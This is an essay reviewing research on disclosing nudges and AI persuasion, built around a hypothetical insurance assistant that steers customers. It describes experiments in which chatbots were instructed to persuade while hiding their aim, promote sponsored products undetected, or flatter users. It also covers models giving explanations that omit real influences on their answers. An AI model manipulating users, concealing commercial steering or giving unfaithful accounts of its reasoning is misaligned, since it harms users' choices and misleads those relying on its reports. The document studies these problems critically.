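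Neither result shows that people resented the default. The drop in autonomy came mainly from participants who had no default and had to answer yes or no. To measure threat, participants were asked whether the format was trying to influence people, which the disclosure had just explained. When participants were asked directly whether they objected to the format, disclosure made no significant difference, and average objections were below 3 out of 9 for every format.

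In the third experiment, almost half of the people who received the disclosure failed a question about it. But those who passed gave similar ratings, so the mild reactions were not simply due to people missing the disclosure.

The meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues also suggests that disclosure has little effect on attitudes on average, at least for defaults, which make up nearly all of this evidence. Across 40 effects on favourable reactions, such as trust in the source of the nudge, the average effect of disclosure was a g of 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.13). Across 17 effects on unfavourable reactions, such as a sense of lost freedom, it was 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10).

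People can react in opposite ways to different disclosed nudges even when the average effect of disclosure is near zero. Steffel and colleagues found that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was. They had expected the direction of the change to depend on whom the default benefited. The wording of the disclosure may also matter. *Simple nudges that are not so easy* (de Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues, 2020) reports that people tend to respond well when told a nudge's purpose, but are more concerned when the explanation stresses unconscious influence. Explanations of purpose were also the more persuasive kind in Paunov's experiments.

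Disclosure also can't do much to improve people's sense of autonomy when they already rate it at almost 8 out of 9. These experiments are better evidence that disclosure rarely upsets people than that it makes them feel more autonomous.

### Finding out afterwards

Participants cannot be angry that a nudge was hidden from them if they never learn about it, so researchers who want to test for this reaction have to tell them afterwards. Michaelsen, Nyström and colleagues did this in *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* (2021). According to Michaelsen's summary of the results, telling people about a default before they chose did not change their views of the choice architect, but people who learned about it only after choosing thought worse of the architect.

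The two findings come from separate studies, so something other than timing might explain the difference. Steffel and colleagues' landlord experiment helps here because it varied the timing of his explanation within a single study. Michaelsen also lists it among the experiments in which people thought worse of the choice architect when they found out afterward.

Steffel and colleagues had predicted that if the landlord was open about the default from the start, tenants would consider it fairer and be more willing to deal with him again. In an article for The Conversation, *Default choices have big impact*, they wrote that the benefits of openness held even when the choice architect had selfish motives, and that disclosure might make customers more loyal. They recognised that this would disappoint anyone who hoped disclosure would protect consumers. A selfish landlord can explain his default,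 keep most of its effect and improve his reputation.

People might resent a late disclosure because they can no longer use the information, or because they now know that the choice architect could have told them earlier and did not. An experiment could separate these reasons by letting half of the people who receive a late disclosure change their choice. If this half resented the disclosure as much as the other half, the delay itself would be the likely cause. If their resentment disappeared, officials could explain a nudge afterwards without much harm, as long as people still had time to reverse their decisions. People can do so after joining a donor register, for example, but not after eating a lunch they were nudged to choose.

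Thaler and Sunstein warned that a government would face embarrassment if a policy it could not defend came to light. The results on timing suggest that staying silent about a defensible policy is also risky, because people may object to learning about it late. Early disclosure did not harm the choice architect's reputation in these experiments. Staying silent about a default that works equally well when disclosed therefore carries an added risk.

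The size of that risk depends on how likely people are to find out and how badly they would react. The experiments don't measure how likely people are to find out, because the researchers showed the disclosure to every participant. The experiments may also underestimate how badly people would react. The landlord explained himself voluntarily, and a ministry that had to explain itself after a newspaper exposed its donor form would probably look worse, although many applicants would never read the article.

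The results on timing also count against John's suggestion to inform people after a nudge, at least when officials could have told them beforehand with little downside.

### From acceptance to legitimacy

Sunstein (2016), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, warns that public opinion cannot settle whether a nudge is ethically legitimate, because people may not have thought about it carefully and their answers can depend on how the question is asked. For example, he suggests that most people would deny that a government should value young lives above old ones, yet most would rather save 70 children under five than 75 people over eighty.

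Sunstein still gives three reasons for paying attention to what people think. Officials in a democracy will do so anyway, if only to get re-elected. The views of people subject to a nudge are also evidence about whether it is acceptable, and officials should be humble enough to consider them. Finally, a commitment to self-government requires taking citizens' views seriously, especially when officials are unsure what to do. The last two reasons give public approval some moral weight, but the first is only a prediction about how officials will behave.

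A stronger argument is that each person is the best judge of whether a nudge left them in control. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and one could apply the same standard to autonomy. In the donation experiment, people who understood the disclosure and had money at stake still reported high autonomy. A critic who says they were mistaken has to explain why we should believe people who say they control their other everyday choices, which also come with defaults and layouts.

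The main objection is that people may not notice successful manipulation. A viewer of Bovens's subliminal carrots would say he was in full control, because he never consciously saw them. Similarly, in the experiment with the ten appliances, the default doubled the number of green appliances, yet people with and without it felt about equally in control. The default may have been harmless, but we could not tell from these ratings. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018), in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, found that people think such techniques work better on others than on themselves, which is another reason not to rely on people's own sense of how much they were influenced.

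Autonomy can also mean more than feeling in control. De Ridder and colleagues distinguish the freedom to choose among options, the capacity to make choices, and living in a way that fits one's identity. Someone might feel entirely in control while choosing a pension that doesn't fit her plans. A questionnaire given minutes after the choice would not reveal this, but asking her again a year later might.

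Survey respondents know about the nudge they are judging because the survey describes it, but their approval is mostly about its purpose. Sunstein asked 563 Americans about 34 nudges and found that most people supported those whose aims they considered legitimate and in line with most people's interests and values, including several nudges that he thought were arguably manipulative. Most respondents rejected subliminal advertising, but a substantial minority accepted it as a way to reduce smoking and overeating. If people approve of fruit beside the till because they think fruit is healthy, we don't know whether they think the shop should explain why it is there.

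Majority approval also does not resolve the minority's objections. In Jung and Mellers's survey, 51 per cent opposed the donor default and 39 per cent supported it. Even if these figures were reversed, Bovens would want the objectors to be able to spot the nudge.

Felsen and colleagues go further, arguing that where the public is indifferent between conscious and subconscious influences, policymakers "gain license to use the most effective tools", including covert ones. The obvious candidate is their productivity scenario, in which respondents showed no significant preference either way. But the lack of a significant preference doesn't show that people are indifferent. The survey also described how the programme worked, and included no question about whether an employer could move the snacks without telling the staff. Some respondents may have been happy with the move itself, but the experiments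 on late disclosure suggest that some people would mind not being told.

People's judgements are therefore more useful for warning officials about a nudge than for justifying it. Officials have a strong reason to reconsider a nudge if people who understand it object, but they learn very little when people who don't know about it fail to complain. Someone who believes that governments owe people an explanation can accept that many applicants would happily do without one. But an applicant can decline an explanation only if she knows there is something to explain, and a short notice at the licensing counter would tell her that.

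## Experiments that tell people an AI is influencing them

A chatbot's influence takes much more to disclose than a form at the licensing counter, where a notice has to explain only one box. A chatbot can influence someone through the options it mentions, their order, how it describes them and the arguments it makes, and any of these can change with the next reply. Researchers have so far tested disclosing only some of this. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, telling people that they were dealing with an AI had no detectable effect on its influence. Telling them that it might be trying to change their minds cut its influence by about half in political conversations.

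Most of these experiments concern persuasion rather than nudging in the strict sense. A default can work without giving anyone a reason, whereas a chatbot arguing for denser housing gives reasons that people can examine. But such a chatbot also selects and words facts to suit its case, so part of its influence is framing.

### Telling people that the source is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how much they agreed with one of four policy positions, such as that college athletes should earn salaries. Participants then read a message of about 100 words defending the position and answered again. An AI model wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that they would receive "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that a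 human policy expert had written the message, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Agreement rose by 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. However, the word "expert" in the AI label may have given the AI some authority and offset any distrust of machines.

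Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plainer label in live conversations. In July 2026, just before a European Union rule on identifying chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign. They instructed the chatbot to win support for a particular position with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal.

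One group saw no label. A second group saw a card with an official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner that read "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot". Support for the position rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

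Of the participants who were shown the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, so few had overlooked it. They probably learned nothing from it, because 98 per cent of the group without a label also said that they had been talking to an AI. In that group, 29.5 per cent falsely remembered seeing a label.

Earlier results were less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when an AI was named as the author, and another in which disclosing the AI made little difference when messages were tailored to the reader's personality. Some of the difference may come from what researchers measured, because people can rate a message lower and still change their minds after reading it.

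These results don't show that people are unaffected by learning how an AI steers them, because people who see a label that only identifies the source don't learn what the chatbot is meant to achieve or how. In De Marco and Douglas's terms, the label leaves out the effect facts and the most important nudger fact, which is that somebody designed the conversation to change the person's opinion.

### Telling people that someone has paid

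Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The table's last column gives the average share of the books each person named that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

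| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

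The participants in the fourth row read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of those books. They chose a sponsored book 5.7 points less often than people who had no warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusted for the number of comparisons, the 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so disclosure may have had a sizeable effect that the experiment did not detect. The researchers also ran the versions with and without the warning about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment. Still, people with the warning chose sponsored books about twice as often as people whose chatbot described every book neutrally.

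The label may have drawn attention to the wrong books. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives more, although this is only a correlation. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a book can discount the praise for it, but she has no similar reason to doubt the lukewarm descriptions of the four unlabeled books.

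The 35.1 per cent in the table may understate how many people knew which books were sponsored. Someone who had read the labels might have answered that she noticed no bias, because the promotion was open, and so scored zero.

There is better evidence that the disclosure left something out. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and the researchers repeated the offer after explaining the whole experiment. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in every group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had read the warning. Some of these people evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

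*LLMAdBench* (2026) also compares advertisements in chatbot answers with and without a "Sponsored" label, but it measures which answers people prefer, not whether the advertisements influence them.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same card and badge as the second, with more text underneath. The text began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would defend. Participants also read the first part of the chatbot's actual instructions, a note that it would use facts and expert opinions, and a statement that it had been told not to mention its aim. A banner repeated the main point throughout the conversation.

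In this group, support for the position rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not have argued differently between groups. Afterwards, 79.1 per cent of participants remembered the disclosure. In an additional analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that if the disclosure affected only those people, it reduced the shift in their views by about 8.6 points.

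People who knew the aim looked harder for flaws in what the chatbot wrote. In the chat, 15.5 per cent of them used a phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no label. Their anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale. Their response looks more like ordinary scrutiny than reactance.

The disclosure also harmed the campaign's reputation. On seven-point scales, participants who saw it rated the campaign's methods about a third of a point less acceptable than those who saw only the AI label, and they supported penalties against the campaign more strongly by a similar amount. Early disclosure did no such harm in the experiments on ordinary defaults. But this campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose, and the disclosure revealed both the purpose and that instruction at once. An honest campaign would have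 no such instruction to disclose, so people might judge it less harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the disclosure as a whole and cannot separate the effects of its parts.

Participants also had to stay for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion, which would reduce its influence further.

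A much less specific warning may work just as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with a chatbot. In the second, they discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

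Before the conversation, some participants read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read this and also learned which side their chatbot would take, for example that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with the statement.

Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side. The warnings reduced this by 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 37 to 60. The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Orchinik and Rand do not report how many people took in the warning.

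In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The difference is tiny, but with 1,216 participants in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

In Bovens's terms, the general warning gives something like type transparency, and the specific one adds token transparency about the current conversation. Bovens thought that type transparency was not enough, yet here the general warning worked about as well as the specific one. However, participants read the general warning just before talking to a chatbot, so they could guess why they were reading it. A user who had accepted the same warning in a company's terms of service months earlier would probably not make that connection.

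It is also unclear whether people became more discerning or just harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand randomly instructed the housing chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals, and found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies and topics. If people discounted facts as much as emotional appeals, the warning may have made good arguments less persuasive too. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

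### Telling people how the AI influences them

A warning about flattery is the closest thing to a disclosure of method in an ordinary chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

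One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw this warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The two fuller banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. They did not detectably change how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The banner that only identified the AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

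The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper claims more than their data support. They had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. For people's sense of being in the right, the 95 per cent intervals for both fuller banners include reductions of about 0.2, so the banners could have had a useful effect. They also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattering instructions. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery influences people, but without that group Ibrahim and colleagues could not measure how much influence there was for a banner to remove.

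Even so, warnings could plausibly do less against flattery than against political argument, because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side can look for the other side's case. It is less obvious what she can do about a chatbot that makes her feel understood, and participants felt just as understood with the banners as without them. Similarly, Steffel and colleagues' tenants knew about the default but seem not to have known how to correct for it.

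Warnings have also failed with writing assistants, which suggest words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and these suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported.

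In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. The study had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Attitudes Tend to Align with AI's Perspective*. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' attitudes, as Naaman told Scientific American.

Scientific American describes the warning as being about possible misinformation, while PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes it as being about the assistant's bias. The difference matters because someone looking for false statements might accept a true but one-sided suggestion. PsyPost also reports that most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced. If that included people who had read the warning,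 they had not applied it to the suggestions they saw.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how such suggestions work, although the study was not designed to establish causes. People adapt a suggestion to their own tone and experience, and in doing so build its framing into their reasoning. A warning may make a writer distrust the assistant, but by then she may regard the argument as her own.

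A far more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which identified manipulative tactics during the conversation. In an early version, a compulsory notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked particular replies as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Opening a tag highlighted the relevant words and showed the tactic's name, how it might influence the user and the hidden aim it could serve.

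People given these disclosures moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than people without them. This is the best evidence so far that explaining an AI's methods as it uses them can protect people. But Smith and colleagues revealed the aim along with the tactics. Learning the aim alone halved persuasion in the political experiments, so revealing the tactics may have added a lot of protection or very little.

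The disclosure also came from a separate tool that accused the chatbot of manipulation, so people had no reason to credit the chatbot with being frank, as they could with the voluntary disclosures in Paunov's experiments. They came to see the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

Twelve people tried the early version in interviews before the main experiment. One had felt pushed by the chatbot without knowing how, and found that the tags made it clearer. But the participants rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it contained too much information. They also had little interest in the disclosures when the manipulation was already obvious.

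### What makes an AI different from a default

Disclosing the purpose of an ordinary default often did not weaken its effect and sometimes strengthened it. In the political experiments, disclosing the chatbot's purpose weakened the chatbot's effect considerably. People who learn that a researcher hopes they will take a longer survey may be glad to help, but few people want to change their political opinions to help a campaign. Learning the chatbot's purpose also gives people a reason to think it has left out the other side's best facts.

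A chatbot can also respond to the disclosure, whereas a sign beside the fruit is the same for everyone and cannot answer objections. Salvi and colleagues' openly promotional chatbots sometimes turned the disclosure into a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented this by giving their chatbot no information about what participants had read. That made the experiment cleaner, but a company's chatbot could have access to exactly what its users have been told and try to reassure them.

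A chatbot may be less persuasive when it has to hide that it is trying to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that had to avoid detection sold fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them openly with labels. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

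These results do not refute Bovens, who expected a given technique to work better when people did not know about it. The hidden and open chatbots used different techniques, because the hidden one had to push less to stay hidden. The single conversation was also "overt" because the chatbot argued openly, not because people read a disclosure beforehand. The researchers measured that conversation's effect much sooner afterwards than they did for most of the eight weeks' influence, some of which may have faded.

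Each experiment with disclosures lasted a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that a warning would have less effect as people got used to it. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might stop noticing the warning within a week, while the assistant learned more about what persuades her.

Researchers have tested labels that identify an AI or sponsored products, warnings about a persuasive aim, and a few warnings about bias or flattery. DISARM is the only one that explained particular tactics as they occurred. Nobody appears to have tested telling people that a chatbot has adapted its arguments to information about them, although this adaptation is one of the main ways a chatbot differs from a printed form.

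There also seems to be no published experiment that discloses an ordinary nudge, such as a default or the order of a list, in a chatbot or a *recommender system* (software that selects products or films for each user). *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) points out that such systems are a form of choice architecture, since they control which options people see and how they see them. Salvi and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test disclosure with few changes. Their neutral chatbot put a sponsored book first without trying to sell it, and a researcher could add a sentence telling half of the participants that the book is first because people tend to choose what they see first.

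## What a publicity test would ask of an AI system

It takes one sentence to tell a reader why a book is at the top of a list. An AI assistant's influence on someone choosing health insurance is harder to disclose, because the assistant can steer her through what it writes as well as through the order of the plans.

Suppose an insurance broker runs an assistant on its website, using a model that another company trained. A customer asks for help choosing between two plans. Plan A costs €150 a month, and she pays the first €3,000 of her medical bills each year. Plan B costs €250 a month, and she pays the first €500. The assistant lists Plan A first and writes that it "saves you €1,200 a year in premiums". That is true, but it is equally true that Plan A could leave her paying €2,500 a year more in medical bills.

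She would pay €1,800 a year in premiums for Plan A and €3,000 for Plan B. The plans cost the same in total if her bills come to €1,700, because 1,800 + 1,700 = 3,000 + 500. Plan A costs her €1,200 less than Plan B if she has no bills, and €1,300 more if her bills are €3,000 or higher. Suppose also that most of the broker's customers have bills below €1,700, and that the broker earns a larger commission on Plan A.

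The customer can still choose either plan at the same price, so the order and the wording are both nudges.

### Three disclosures for one recommendation

To meet Thaler and Sunstein's principle, the broker only needs a defence that it could give in public if someone asked:

> We show Plan A first because most of our customers need little medical care and pay less with that plan. Anyone can choose Plan B.

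The customer may never read this, and it omits the commission and the customers with large bills. Luban's proposal suggests that the broker should have to defend the list as it actually works. The broker would then have to add that leading with the premium costs some seriously ill customers €1,300 a year, and that the broker earns more when they choose Plan A. A broker that could not say this in public has a good defence only of a flattering description of the list.

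Hausman and Welch's demand for actual disclosure seems to require a published general policy:

> Our assistant may order and describe plans in ways that influence your choice. Some insurers pay us more than others.

A customer who finds this page learns that she should be careful, but not which plan the broker favours or whether the assistant is steering her now. This is type transparency. For token transparency, the broker could put a notice in the conversation:

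> Plan A comes first because it has the lower monthly price, and we earn more if you choose it. People tend to pick the first plan they see. If you expect medical bills above €1,700 this year, Plan B will cost you less.

Bovens might accept less than this, since he did not require the cafeteria to put up a billboard. But even a watchful customer cannot work out the commission from seeing Plan A listed first, so the broker would have to disclose it somewhere she could easily look.

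The notice gives her all three kinds of facts that De Marco and Douglas describe. Its last sentence also supplies the frame the assistant left out, and may help her more than the rest of the notice.

However, the notice covers only the list. If she asks whether Plan B is worth the extra money, the assistant could answer with a string of caveats. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote sponsored books, the chatbots attached caveats, warnings or dampening language to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Labelling the sponsored books only reduced this gap to 64 words.

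Hansen and Jespersen would ask for more than a notice, because the wording is a hidden influence on a deliberate choice. They would want the broker to get the customer's consent to that framing or, better, describe both plans even-handedly. Someone who thinks it is sometimes acceptable to keep nudges secret would have little reason to defend secrecy here, since the notice would help customers choose the plan that suits them.

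### What AI companies have published

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a publicity test. Under this test, influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The model is in the position of Thaler and Sunstein's official. Because the disclosure is hypothetical, the model can pass without telling the customer anything. The test can also catch only influence that the model can identify.

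Publishing the constitution is a form of type transparency. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that publication lets people understand which of Claude's behaviours are intended. If the broker's assistant ran on Claude, a customer who suspected a slanted answer could use the constitution to argue that the slant was a fault, but not to find out whether the answer was slanted.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific about steering. It says that the assistant must not steer users to serve "an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis, which would cover the line about premiums. This wording is from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has updated the document twice since, most recently in August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this rule.

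The words "of its own" matter because the agenda here is the broker's, not the assistant's. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude. In one of the document's examples, OpenAI accepts a shop's instructions to steer customers towards the shop's products and not bring up other shops. In another, a business has the assistant argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know the business changed the assistant's usual neutral stance. A separate rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers, but the broker is not a model provider.

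If the customer asks outright whether the broker earns more from Plan A, whether she gets an honest answer depends on an instruction she cannot see. By default, the assistant should not mislead her, even by withholding something that would materially change her understanding. But the broker can override that default with an explicit instruction. If the broker has marked the commission as confidential, the assistant should normally refuse to answer, and may lie as a last resort. Otherwise, it must not lie to hide the commission. The document also tells the assistant to avoid hinting at hidden messages that the user may not know about, which makes the customer less likely to think of asking.

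OpenAI promises more for its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also states that OpenAI's models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. The promise limits what OpenAI may do, and publishing it is type transparency, but neither gives the broker's customer any information about the list in front of her.

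Published *system prompts*, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins, come closer to doing so. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI did the same for its Grok chatbot in 2025. Anyone who looks up these prompts can learn nudger facts. If the broker published a prompt that read "lead with the monthly premium", a watchful customer could recognise the tactic in her own conversation. But the AI companies publish prompts for their own apps, not for the broker's. A prompt also doesn't reveal habits that a model acquired in training.

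Few users are likely to read a company's published prompt, wherever it appears. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure that weakened persuasion also quoted the chatbot's instructions, but participants assigned to it saw it on a card just before the conversation.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That standard is much like Bovens's, which relies on a watchful person. Unlike the companies' documents, Article 50 requires disclosure to the person in the conversation. But it requires disclosure of only one fact, which chatbot users mostly know already, and an AI label alone made no detectable difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

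The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU had postponed other parts of the Act, including the obligations for high-risk systems, through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), national authorities can already enforce Article 50. The article also requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that part, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are meant to help authorities and companies apply the article consistently.

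Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI systems rather than requiring them to be transparent. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Omnibus left the Act's prohibitions in effect (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

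The broker's list probably would not meet all these conditions. The line about premiums is accurate, both plans are on the screen, and a regulator would have to decide whether losing €1,300 is significant harm. Article 5 is more likely to apply to an assistant that invented a deadline or lied about what Plan B covers. A lot of ordinary steering falls outside both Article 5 and Article 50, so the Act doesn't ban it or require anyone to disclose it, though consumer and insurance law may apply.

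Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a different model, the EU's regulation on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also explain the logic and main parameters used to select them. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but a similar rule for the broker would require it to disclose the commission and any personal details that affected which plan came first.

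### Why a cafeteria is easier

The cafeteria manager decides where the salad goes, so diners know whom to ask about it. The assistant's answer could have at least three sources. The broker may have told it to favour Plan A. The company that trained the model may have rewarded cheerful, confident answers, which make the first plan sound better than it is. Or the model may favour low monthly prices because much of its training text does, although nobody intended it to.

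The last possibility resembles the clerk's copied template because nobody planned the steering. Each company could then truthfully say that it never decided to play down Plan B. There would be no nudge to disclose under Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's definition, but the customer with large bills would still lose €1,300.

Even a gentle instruction can influence what a model recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier study in which an operator gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight, and most of them recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

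Diners also all see the same counter, so one observant person can alert the others, whereas the assistant talks to each customer separately. It could show Plan A first to people who seem hurried and Plan B first to people who ask careful questions, and no single conversation would look odd, because one of the plans has to come first. Ivanković and Engelen's public register would also be hard to keep if the assistant worded the costs differently for each customer.

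Labels work best when advertising is distinct from the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that AI assistants currently show most advertising in clearly labelled, separate units. ChatGPT, for example, may show ads below its responses to some users. But *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that commercial influence can also change the answer itself, including which products appear and how the assistant describes their competitors. It proposes that users be able to distinguish sponsored influence from what the system would otherwise have written.

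A customer cannot see the answer she would have received without the instruction to favour Plan A. The broker could produce that answer by running the same question without the instruction, then show her both answers or at least tell her that Plan B would have come first.

### Asking the assistant why

The customer could also ask the assistant why it put Plan A first, which isn't possible with a cafeteria counter. If the answers were reliable, each customer could get token transparency on request. However, recent research suggests the answers are useful but incomplete.

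*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict its decisions. Explanations from the best models eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors, while those from the weakest eliminated 11 per cent. Eliminating a third of errors would, for example, raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. Explanations therefore contain information about how models decide, but even with the best ones, the predictors still made about two thirds as many errors as they did without them.

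An explanation can also improve predictions overall but omit the reason the customer most needs to know. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for such omissions. A language model suggests factors that might affect a decision. The method then changes one factor at a time in the input, tests statistically whether the decisions change, and checks whether the model being tested mentioned that factor in its written reasoning. Across seven models and three tasks, the search found influences that the models did not mention. Researchers had already found some of these by hand, such as applicants' race and gender in hiring, but others were new, such as the formality of applicants' writing.

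*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons for doubting models' explanations of themselves. A model may give a coherent but misleading reason because that reason is likely to please the user, and the same question can produce different explanations on different runs. Asking a model to explain itself may also change its decision. A customer who asks for reasons first might therefore get a different list from the one she would otherwise have seen. The explanation could accurately describe the new list without showing how the ordinary list steers people.

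Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanations. As *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges, they can only check whether the explanations are consistent with the model's behavior. An outside auditor could test the assistant in a similar way by removing the instruction about Plan A, or changing the customer's medical history, and seeing whether the order or wording changed. A change would be evidence of the influence, whatever the assistant had said about it.

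All of this research is about why a model produces an answer. The customer may also want to know how much the answer influences her, and she could not learn that from even a perfect account of the model's reasons. Someone would have to measure what customers choose when they see different lists. The broker might have those figures, but the model would have them only if the broker supplied them.

A model can apply Anthropic's publicity test only to influences it can detect. If it cannot detect that an applicant's writing style affected its decision, it cannot check whether it would be comfortable disclosing that influence. The test is better suited to tactics that a model can recognise in its own answer, such as false urgency.

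### If the notice changes nothing

No published experiment seems to have tested disclosure on an insurance assistant, so what follows is inferred from experiments on other choices. Disclosed defaults mostly kept much of their effect, while a warning about a chatbot's political aim removed about half of the chatbot's effect. The broker's notice would therefore tell customers more, but it could leave much of the steering in place, and many might choose the same plan as they would have without it.

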